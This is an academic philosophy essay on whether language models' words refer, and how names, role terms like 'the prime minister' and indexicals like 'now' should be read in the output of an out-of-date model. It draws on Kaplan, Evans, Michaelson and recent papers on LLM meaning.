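Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, thinks Koch has misunderstood training. In his view, training uses texts only as data about which words tend to follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where the books' meaning doesn't affect the count. He concludes that training doesn't connect a model to any chain of communication.

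Wheeler argues that reference comes instead from what the designers intended. A thermostat that shows "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth because its makers designed it to, even though it has no intentions. He also imagines that he and his son, both named Samuel, share an email account. An automatic message from their bank to "Samuel" refers to one of them in particular, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Similarly, developers designed ChatGPT to produce true and relevant sentences, and it produces them when the design works.

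Wheeler supports his account of training partly with ChatGPT's replies to his questions, which are weak evidence of how ChatGPT works. One reply he prints even attributes to models "the same causal continuity that secures reference for human speakers", which is closer to Koch's view than to his. The comparison with counting also leaves out the fact that training produces a system that uses the same names again in similar sentences, whereas a count produces a number.

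The two are closer than they seem, because Wheeler agrees that it matters who wrote the training text. He thinks that if an exact duplicate of a model came into being by accident, its sentences would be neither true nor false.

### Libraries, photocopiers and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with an idea they credit to the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that language models, like libraries and printing presses, pass on what people have written without having beliefs or intentions of their own. In every copy of a biography of Shakespeare, his name refers to the poet because it did when the author wrote it. This holds even if a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference.

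Models also write sentences that aren't in their training data, so the comparison has to cover new sentences too. If a program picks single words at random from a collection of texts, its "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet. But if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by luck. A slightly better program takes a sentence from the texts and replaces the name in it. Its output "Plato was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

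According to Lederman and Mahowald, a large model preserves intelligibility, so it produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Text is intelligible in their sense if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. The model's new sentences can therefore inherit their meaning from old ones. This also helps answer Wheeler, because the names on a photocopy still refer even though the photocopier registers light and dark, not sentences.

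New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. GPT-4 produced "Marion Starlight", a critic of the French monarchy with ties to the Committee of Public Safety, whose life and execution match Robespierre's. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training data calls him that, so GPT-4 had no earlier use to copy. A model can also draw a picture with typed characters and name its parts, which didn't exist before the model drew them.

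Perhaps the reference comes from some person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups:

- **Raters:** People rate a model's answers during training, but models without that training can probably invent names too.
- **Developers:** Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words referred, which is a difficulty for Wheeler as well.
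- **Users:** The request for a new name could come from a program that generates prompts at random.
- **Readers:** They are the most promising source, but if a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, and it still wouldn't be a word.

The remaining possibility is that models have intentions themselves. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behavior well, whatever goes on inside it. If this view is right, Lederman and Mahowald think there is evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, and models wouldn't need to be conscious to have them. A model could then introduce a name just as a person does. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for a simpler answer, that a model's familiar words refer but the names it invents don't. That would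 hardly matter when the world changes after training, because people, not models, invent names like "Number 10 North".

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that models can't have those intentions.

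For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window," meaning the animal. Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she has said something false, and conclude that her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though the situation suggested the other meaning. They extend the point to all words, arguing that any string could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker has to intend to follow the conventions of a particular one. This intention can be implicit, as when people talk without thinking about what words mean.

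To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe how models process text. The software that splits text into tokens relies on how often sequences of characters occur, not on what they mean. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, and the same kind of network can work on proteins or brain scans. Nothing in this process marks a model's numbers as standing for words. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning it has.

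The claim about "bat" is true only where the word enters the model. Later layers add information from earlier words, so the vectors come to differ, as they did for "Ronaldo" in sentences about different years. The argument therefore doesn't establish the second premise, though the premise could still be true, since a difference between vectors isn't an intention. The first premise is most convincing for ambiguous words. For a name with one famous bearer, it relies on the general claim that only intentions can tie a string to the conventions of English, which Koch denies, as do Lederman and Mahowald.

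Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the comparison with photocopiers. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also produce identical copies from identical pages in English and English*, and each copy would keep the meaning of its original. The Twin Earth thought experiment was meant to show that two speakers can be internally alike and still refer to different things, so an externalist can accept the English* example and still hold that a model's words refer.

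Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that people learn from chatbots. In their view, readers treat the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it an "ersatz" meaning.

### What remains to ask about changed referents

If a model's words inherit their reference from the training texts, what they refer to depends on which texts and uses count. The training texts may use "AT&T" for two companies. If people start using a name for something else after the cutoff, the model's word could keep the referent it had in the texts or take on the new one. Koch leaves this question open, as do Lederman and Mahowald. It is also open on Mandelkern and Linzen's account if models belong to our speech community. Green answers that words have their usual meaning, but the usual meaning can change, so the same question arises. Wheeler would have to ask whether designers intend a model's names to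 refer as people used them at the cutoff or as people use them at the time of the query. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, draws on Gareth Evans, who held that a name's referent can change without anyone intending it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's words have no referents, so there are none for a change in the world to alter, but people still have to decide how to interpret its text. Suppose that in December 2026 a model with a December 2025 cutoff writes that the prime minister opposes a rise in rail fares. A reader could take this to be about Andy Burnham, the prime minister when the text was written, or Keir Starmer, the prime minister at the cutoff. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend the interpretation from which the reader can expect to learn the most. A reader who knows the cutoff should therefore usually take the sentence to be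 about Starmer. A reader who doesn't know it will probably take the sentence to be about Burnham and may come to believe something false.

They can therefore describe an outdated answer without mentioning reference, as text that would once have given a reader a true belief about the present but now gives a false one. Benchmarks could still score such answers as they do today.

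## What the terms of an out-of-date model refer to

In December 2026, a model with a December 2025 cutoff writes, "The prime minister used to be the chief public prosecutor for England and Wales." Keir Starmer had that job from 2008 to 2013, and Andy Burnham never did. Assuming a model's words refer at all, the sentence is true if "the prime minister" refers to Starmer and false if it refers to Burnham.

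Philosophers have detailed theories of what human speakers' words refer to after the world changes. Few have applied these theories to language models, and hardly any to out-of-date ones. Most conclusions drawn from these theories about out-of-date models therefore go beyond what the philosophers wrote.

### A role with a new holder

When Mary and John each say "I am a philosopher," they follow the same rule, that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, but they make claims about different people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* explains, the philosopher David Kaplan called this kind of rule a word's character, and what the word refers to in a given context its content. For Kaplan, a context includes at least a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world.

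"Current" also follows a fixed rule. In the notation for facts that change, the rule for "the current prime minister" in a context $c$ is

$$\text{referent}(c) = a^*(\text{United Kingdom}, \text{head of government}, t_c),$$

where $t_c$ is the time of the context. People usually understand plain "the prime minister" in the same way. The rule doesn't mention any office holder, so a model from 2025 can have exactly the same rule as one from 2026. Its information is out of date, but its vocabulary isn't.

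The remaining choice is $t_c$, which could be the time when the training text ends, when the model writes the sentence, or when someone reads it. The last two are nearly the same in a live chat, but they differ if someone saves the answer and reads it later.

Philosophers have argued about a similar choice since *The Answering Machine Paradox* (Sidelle, 1991) discussed recorded telephone greetings. By Kaplan's rules, "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, so "I am not here now" should always be false. Yet a caller who hears it on an answering machine learns something true.

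Connolly (2017), in *I'm Here Now, But I Won't Be Here When You Get This*, keeps Kaplan's rules. On this account, "now" refers to the time of recording, and the caller learns the truth by joining in the pretense that the owner is speaking live. Someone who writes "I need a wash" on a dirty car relies on a similar pretense, that cars can talk.

Other philosophers change the rules for what "now" refers to. Sidelle holds that recording an answering-machine greeting arranges for a later utterance, and Jonathan Cohen holds that "now" refers to the time when the machine plays the word. A postcard that reads "It's beautiful here now" is a problem for both, because its "now" refers to the time of writing. Stefano Predelli holds that "now" refers to the time the speaker intends, though this would allow someone to say "now" and refer to 1971. Komarine Romdenh-Romluc holds instead that it refers to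 the time that an ideally informed and attentive audience would recognize as the relevant one.

*Shifty Characters* (Michaelson 2014) proposes that the rules for "I", "here" and "now" change with the recording technology. But wills and postcards are both written, and "now" in a will can refer to the day the lawyer reads it aloud, while on a postcard it usually refers to the time of writing. *On Detonating* (Radulescu 2025) compares "now" to a bomb that goes off when a condition is met. The writer chooses the condition from a short list, such as "when I write this" or "when someone reads this", and "now" refers to the time it is met.

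To apply these accounts to a model, suppose its training cutoff is September 2024. On January 10, 2025, ten days before Joe Biden left office, a company uses the model to write a web page that includes the sentence "The current president is Joe Biden." Someone reads the page in December 2026, and on the day they read it, the model writes the same sentence in a chat.

| Account | Sentence on the web page | Sentence in the chat |
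|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, as defended by Connolly | True | False |
| Sidelle, Cohen | False | False |
| Predelli | Depends on the intended time | Depends on whose intention counts |
| Romdenh-Romluc | Probably true, since an ideal reader would know the page's date | False |
| *Shifty Characters* | Depends on the rule for web pages | False |
| Radulescu | True if the company meant the day of writing, false if it meant the day of reading | False |

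The accounts give different results for the web page, but nearly all give the same result for the chat, and none automatically selects the date of the training text. A model composes new sentences rather than replaying old ones, which weakens the best argument for that date, that a model is something like a recording of what people wrote up to 2024. Even if a model were a recording, the date of the training text might not be the right one. Radulescu discusses a station master who records "The train now approaching does not stop here." If the message plays as a stopping train arrives, the station master has asserted something false, whatever was true on the day of the recording.

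An out-of-date model is like a sailor who comes home after two years without news and names the old president as the current one. The sailor's claim is about today, so it is false, even though it would have been true two years ago. To make a true claim about the earlier date, the sailor or the model has to mention that date, as in "As of September 2024, the president is Joe Biden."

Predelli describes a case much like that of an old model still in use. Someone leaves a note saying "I am not here now", expecting a friend to read it at a certain hour, but the friend arrives later. Predelli thinks "now" refers to the expected hour. Radulescu thinks it refers to the actual time of reading if the writer meant "when you read this" and just expected that to be earlier. Developers may expect people to use a model for a year or two, and somebody may still be running it in 2030. They presumably want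 its answers to be about the time of the question, whenever that is, so on Radulescu's account "current" would refer to 2030.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, doubt that "now" and "here" in a model's output refer to anything. They ask what location a model's "here" could denote, and argue that models can't form the intentions that many such words require. Their point about "here" is a good one. Connolly notes that a phone company plays voicemail greetings from a processing center, but callers take "here" to mean the address they dialed. So the location of a chatbot's hardware needn't settle what its "here" refers to, and a chatbot has no address to use instead.

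"Now" is easier to interpret because every answer appears at some time, and it also seems to depend less on the speaker's intentions. John Perry distinguished automatic words such as "tomorrow", which get their referents from a rule and public facts, from discretionary words such as "that", which depend on what the speaker intends. He counted "now" as discretionary because it can cover a second or a decade. For "the current prime minister", the length of that period matters only around a change of office.

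Connolly's notion of make-believe may best describe prompts with a false date. In the Vietnamese tests, when researchers told models that it was January 1, 2025, the models gave the old provinces. Those answers were false about the present but true within the pretense set up by the prompt.

### When the description doesn't fit

By Kaplan's rule, the sentence about the chief prosecutor is about Burnham and is false. Keith Donnellan's 1966 work suggests how it might still be about Starmer. Someone at a party may ask, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" and be asking about a particular man even if his glass contains water. Donnellan called this a referential use of the description. In an attributive use, the speaker means whoever fits it, as when a detective with no suspect says, "Smith's murderer is insane."

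Attributive sentences still hold after the office holder changes. "The prime minister chairs the cabinet" was true under Starmer and is true under Burnham. The sentence about the prosecutor is different because its information comes from texts about one man. If someone who had missed the news said that sentence with Starmer in mind, Donnellan could count it as a true statement about Starmer.

Saul Kripke objected in 1977 that this confuses what a speaker refers to with what the speaker's words refer to. The person who missed the news means Starmer, but the words "the prime minister" refer to Burnham. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists also disagree about whether a phrase like "that philosopher" can refer to someone who isn't a philosopher.

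A model may have no speaker's reference in Kripke's sense. Having a person in mind is a mental state, and many philosophers who think models' words refer don't assume that models have mental states. Grindrod makes a similar suggestion about the word "that", drawing on Eliot Michaelson and Ethan Nowak's view that a single use of it can have more than one referent, including one that depends on the speaker's mind and one that is publicly accessible. Grindrod thinks that, on this view, models' words could have meaning without any intentions behind them. If the same is true of role terms, which Grindrod doesn't discuss, the model's "the prime minister" refers only to Burnham.

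Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a proper theory of human language applies to chatbots unchanged. People have intentions when they speak, but what they say can differ from what they have in mind. On that view, a sentence can be about Burnham even when all the information behind it is about Starmer.

The verdict changes if the model uses the name first: "Keir Starmer is the prime minister. He used to be the chief public prosecutor." The first sentence is false and the second is true, because "he" refers to Starmer. Una Stojnić's earlier work explains this without appealing to the speaker's intentions. On her account, a pronoun refers to the most prominent suitable thing in the discourse, which grammar and the relations between sentences determine. Grindrod warns that theories without intentions often rely on gestures or tone of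 voice, which a model lacks, but in this example the text is enough to determine what "he" refers to.

### An old name for a renamed body

According to the causal theory of names, a name refers to whatever its chain of use leads back to, even if its spelling changes along the way. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) gives the example of a family dog called Randy who becomes famous online as "Candy" because of a typo. People who have only heard the name "Candy" are still talking about the same dog.

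Deliberately renaming a thing does not break the chain of use that connects the old name to it. If a model trained before 2001 writes, "Andersen Consulting has an office in London," the name refers to the firm now called Accenture, and the sentence is true.

The old name still refers to the firm as it is now, not only as it was before 2001. People say "Stalingrad is now called Volgograd," which would make no sense if "Stalingrad" had stopped referring to the present city. A model that uses an old name may confuse a reader who doesn't know it, but the name still refers to the same thing.

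The name of an abolished body also keeps its referent, just as "Aristotle" still refers to a man who died long ago. "The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy was founded in 2016" is true, and "The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy sets energy policy" is now false.

### A name that has passed to a new bearer

Names can change bearers by accident, and Gareth Evans used one such case in 1973 to attack the causal theory. Michaelson gives a simplified version. Sailors use "Madagascar" for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo learns the name from them and intends to use it as they do, but comes to believe it is an island. Mapmakers then draw a large island with that label. Around 1500 a Portuguese captain, Diogo Dias, sails off course, comes upon a large island and takes it for the one on the map. Everyone in the chain has tried to use the name for what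 it already referred to. By the causal theory, "Madagascar" should still refer to the mainland, but it plainly refers to the island.

Evans later based an account on naming practices. A naming practice is a body of information that a community associates with a thing, though some of it may be false. Some members of the community, the producers, deal with the thing directly, so they can recognize it and add new information. The others, the consumers, only take in what people have said about it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" but can still use it to refer to him.

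Grindrod argues that language models are only consumers, never producers, in the practices of using names. They have evidently stored the information associated with a name, since they can rephrase and expand on it. Even older models could often tell whether a name belonged to a person, a place or an organization. Their words refer, but only because people with more direct access to the world keep the practices going. Grindrod adds that a consumer with enough influence might change a practice, as an ancient historian could by spreading a falsehood about Aristotle.

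Evans also required the speaker to intend to take part in a particular practice. Grindrod drops that requirement, but it is harder to drop when two practices share a name. A model trained only on text from before November 2005, when SBC took over AT&T Corporation and its name, might be asked about AT&T in 2026 and write, "AT&T helped lay the first transatlantic telephone cable." The old company did so in 1956. SBC didn't exist until the 1980s, so the sentence is false if "AT&T" refers to today's company.

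Everything the model has stored under the name "AT&T" comes from people who dealt with the old company, which is a reason to think the model's use of the name refers to that company. But the user asked about today's AT&T, and a reply normally uses a name in the same sense as the question. If someone asked the returning sailor about AT&T, the sailor's answer would be about the company the person meant, even if every detail came from memories of the old one.

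What a name refers to most plausibly depends on where the model gets it. In a reply to a question about today's AT&T, the name refers to today's company and the sentence is false. If the model brings up AT&T unprompted in an essay on undersea cables, the name more likely refers to the old company, which would make the sentence true. This view goes beyond Grindrod and Evans, but it fits the finding that some models answer questions about Vietnam using whichever map the names in the question come from.

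### A defense of the causal theory

Michaelson thinks the causal theory can account for the name "Madagascar" if people can name things without meaning to. Michaelson distinguishes an accidental naming from a simple mistake by what happens afterward. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first scat singing only because other singers took up the style. Similarly, Dias's use of "Madagascar" for the island counts as naming it because it was the first significant step toward today's use of the name. On this view, which Michaelson calls Futurism, what a name refers to can depend partly on what happens after someone utters it.

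Michael Devitt defended the causal theory in 1981 by arguing that reference shifts gradually. On his account, each use of "Madagascar" that came from seeing the island counted against the old referent, and the reference changed once these uses outweighed the older ones. Michaelson objects that this requires a rule for how much weight to give older uses. Devitt's account also implies that Dias's crew, after months on the island, were still making false statements about the mainland.

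If Devitt's view extends to models, chatbots might slow a name's shift to a new referent, because old models go on producing text based on the old one. But Devitt counts the thoughts that cause people to use a name. If models have no thoughts, their output affects the shift only through the people who read it and repeat it.

We don't need Futurism to explain the AT&T case, because SBC took over the name deliberately. The version Michaelson prefers, in which one utterance can belong to two practices at once, is more useful. Dias thought he was both using the name as others did and talking about the island in front of him. On this view, his "Madagascar" refers to the mainland relative to the old practice and to the island relative to the new one, and there may be no simple answer to what it refers to overall. If the same is true of the old model, its sentence about the cable is true relative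 to the practice in its training text and false relative to its user's practice.

### Can frozen weights switch?

People who move to new surroundings don't immediately change what they are talking about. Michaelson imagines that someone carries Olop, a sleeping hermit in Madagascar, to an exact copy of the island on Twin Earth. Olop notices nothing and goes on calling the place "Madagascar". Most philosophers, following a 1988 paper by Tyler Burge, say that Olop's word keeps referring to the old island for quite some time before it comes to refer to the new one. Philosophers call this slow switching.

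Olop's word changes its referent because Olop goes on living on the new island. A model with fixed weights has no comparable history after release, since in 2030 it will have the same stored information, from the same sources, as on its first day. No source seems to have discussed slow switching in an out-of-date model, but if ongoing contact changes the referent, the weights alone can't produce the same kind of switch.

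A speech community might change what it uses a word for after a model is trained. If experts began using "elm" for another tree, the word's referent might change even for people who can't tell an elm from a beech. The same could happen to a model's word if the model belongs to today's speech community and not just to the one that wrote its training text. Its conversations with today's users are some reason to think it does. Baggio and Murphy are skeptical, partly because models can't locate themselves in social and physical space, and say that models would be highly atypical members at best.

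A prompt can change what a name refers to much faster. If a search fetches a 2026 article about AT&T, the model can use the name as the article does in its next sentence. The effect ends when the article is no longer in the prompt, so it is more like borrowing a name for one conversation than like slow switching.

An out-of-date model can also mix facts about two companies with the same name, as in "AT&T, which helped lay the first transatlantic telephone cable, raised its dividend yesterday." The first part comes from what the model learned in training about one company and the second from an article about another, so the whole sentence isn't true of either. Michaelson leaves open whether a speaker who has confused two bearers of a name can still pass on the ability to think about either. A reader who learns about AT&T from that sentence is in much the same position as someone who learned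 about Madagascar from Dias.

Continued training is the closest match to Olop's case, because each update adds uses of the name for its new bearer. Replaying older training data would slow the shift in reference. There would probably be a period when neither company was clearly the referent, and none of these theories determines how many updates would end it.

### When later use settles earlier meaning

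Futurism about names is related to a broader view called temporal externalism. *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) defines it as the view that developments after an utterance can partly determine what its words meant. The paper argues that this can be true of some words for natural kinds and some proper names.

In a well-known example from the philosopher Mark Wilson, islanders who have never seen an aircraft have a word for birds. If they first see a plane in flight, they will call it a great silver bird. If they first find it lying in the jungle, they will call it a great silver house, and their word for birds won't cover planes. Either way, they will feel that they are using the word as they always have. A temporal externalist can agree, and say that what the word covered before the plane arrived depended on how they would first encounter it.

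One objection to letting the future help determine reference is that the islanders couldn't have known what they meant. Externalists already accept some such ignorance, since people referred to H2O before they knew any chemistry. But those people could in principle have found out by examining the water, whereas the islanders had nothing to examine. The view also makes it hard to say when a meaning is final, because later developments could always revise it. Michaelson concedes that the view is "likely to strike many as highly counterintuitive".

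When a term comes to apply to new things, it is often simpler to say that its meaning changed, or that a constant rule picked out new things, than to say that it referred to them all along. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) studied the term "language models" in 7,650 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2023. It found that researchers use the term for whichever models seem relevant and representative at the time, so its referents can change completely. That makes it similar to a role term, and a paper from 2020 that used it need not have been about ChatGPT.

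If temporal externalism is true, what a model's words referred to in 2024 could depend on how people use those words in 2026, even though the model's weights are frozen. But later use can settle a word's reference only where earlier use left it open. "Superintelligence" already had an established meaning before President Trump's order of September 2026, so the order didn't change what the word referred to in older models' writing.

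The view is more plausible for short periods of uncertainty, such as a single conversation or the weeks when one company is taking over another's name. Grindrod briefly suggests that Futurism could help explain which of two meanings a model's word has, because the rest of the conversation could determine it. If a chatbot mentions AT&T, the user asks about this year's prices, and the chatbot answers about today's company, that exchange could determine which AT&T the first mention referred to.

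### A name the user brings

A user asks an old model without search when Number 10 North will open. The name came into use after the model's cutoff, so the model guesses from the familiar words and describes an extension to the prime minister's house in Downing Street. There are at least three candidates for what "Number 10 North" refers to in that answer: the thing the user asked about, the imaginary extension, or nothing.

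The imaginary extension is the weakest candidate. If a name referred to whatever fitted its user's description, nobody could be wrong about something they had just heard of. The logic student Luke could be wrong about Peano after reading a single sentence, and the user's question gives the model about as much information. So the model's guess is a false statement about the thing the user meant. Unlike the names that Lederman and Mahowald got GPT-4 to invent, this name was used by someone before the model used it.

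Philosophers such as Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that borrowing a name takes an intention that models can't have, so on their view a name that a model picks up from a user refers to nothing in the model's reply. The name also refers to nothing if the user made it up as a test. The model might write the same reply to a genuine question and to a hoax, but on an externalist view the name would refer to something only in the reply to the genuine question. The replies would differ in this way only because of the user's history with the name, much as "water" refers to different substances on Earth and Twin Earth.

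In Evans's terms, a user who has been to the place is a producer, and the model is a consumer until the conversation ends. The next user who mentions the name starts a new chain, which may lead back to a different thing.

### What experiments can contribute

Van Adrichem and colleagues found no single "present" inside the models they tested, since the year a model stated could differ from the year its verb tenses implied. This is a problem for Predelli's account if the relevant intention is the model's own, because such a model has no obvious single time to mean by "now". The accounts of Kaplan, Sidelle and Cohen avoid this problem because they take the time from the context rather than from the speaker's mind. That is a reason to prefer them for models, even if a different account is best for human speakers.

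Other experiments test how models interpret words whose referents depend on context. *Un-considering Contextual Information* (2025) does this for "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". These experiments only test words in text that the model reads, so a model could pass them all even if the words in its own answers referred to nothing.

Behavior alone can't show which company the pre-2005 model refers to as "AT&T". If SBC had bought AT&T Corporation but kept its own name, a model trained on the same text up to 2005 would have the same weights and give the same answers. But if what a name refers to depends at all on how people use it today, "AT&T" could refer to different companies in that model's replies and the actual model's, and no test of the models themselves would reveal the difference.

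Experiments can still supply facts that a given theory needs. In his 1973 paper, Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information a speaker associates with it. If that applies to models, it would help to know how many training passages that use the name "AT&T" are about each company, and whether the model stores the two sets of facts separately or mixes them. Researchers could investigate both questions with an open model whose training data is public. They could ask it about each company with and without a date, then trace its answers back to the training text.
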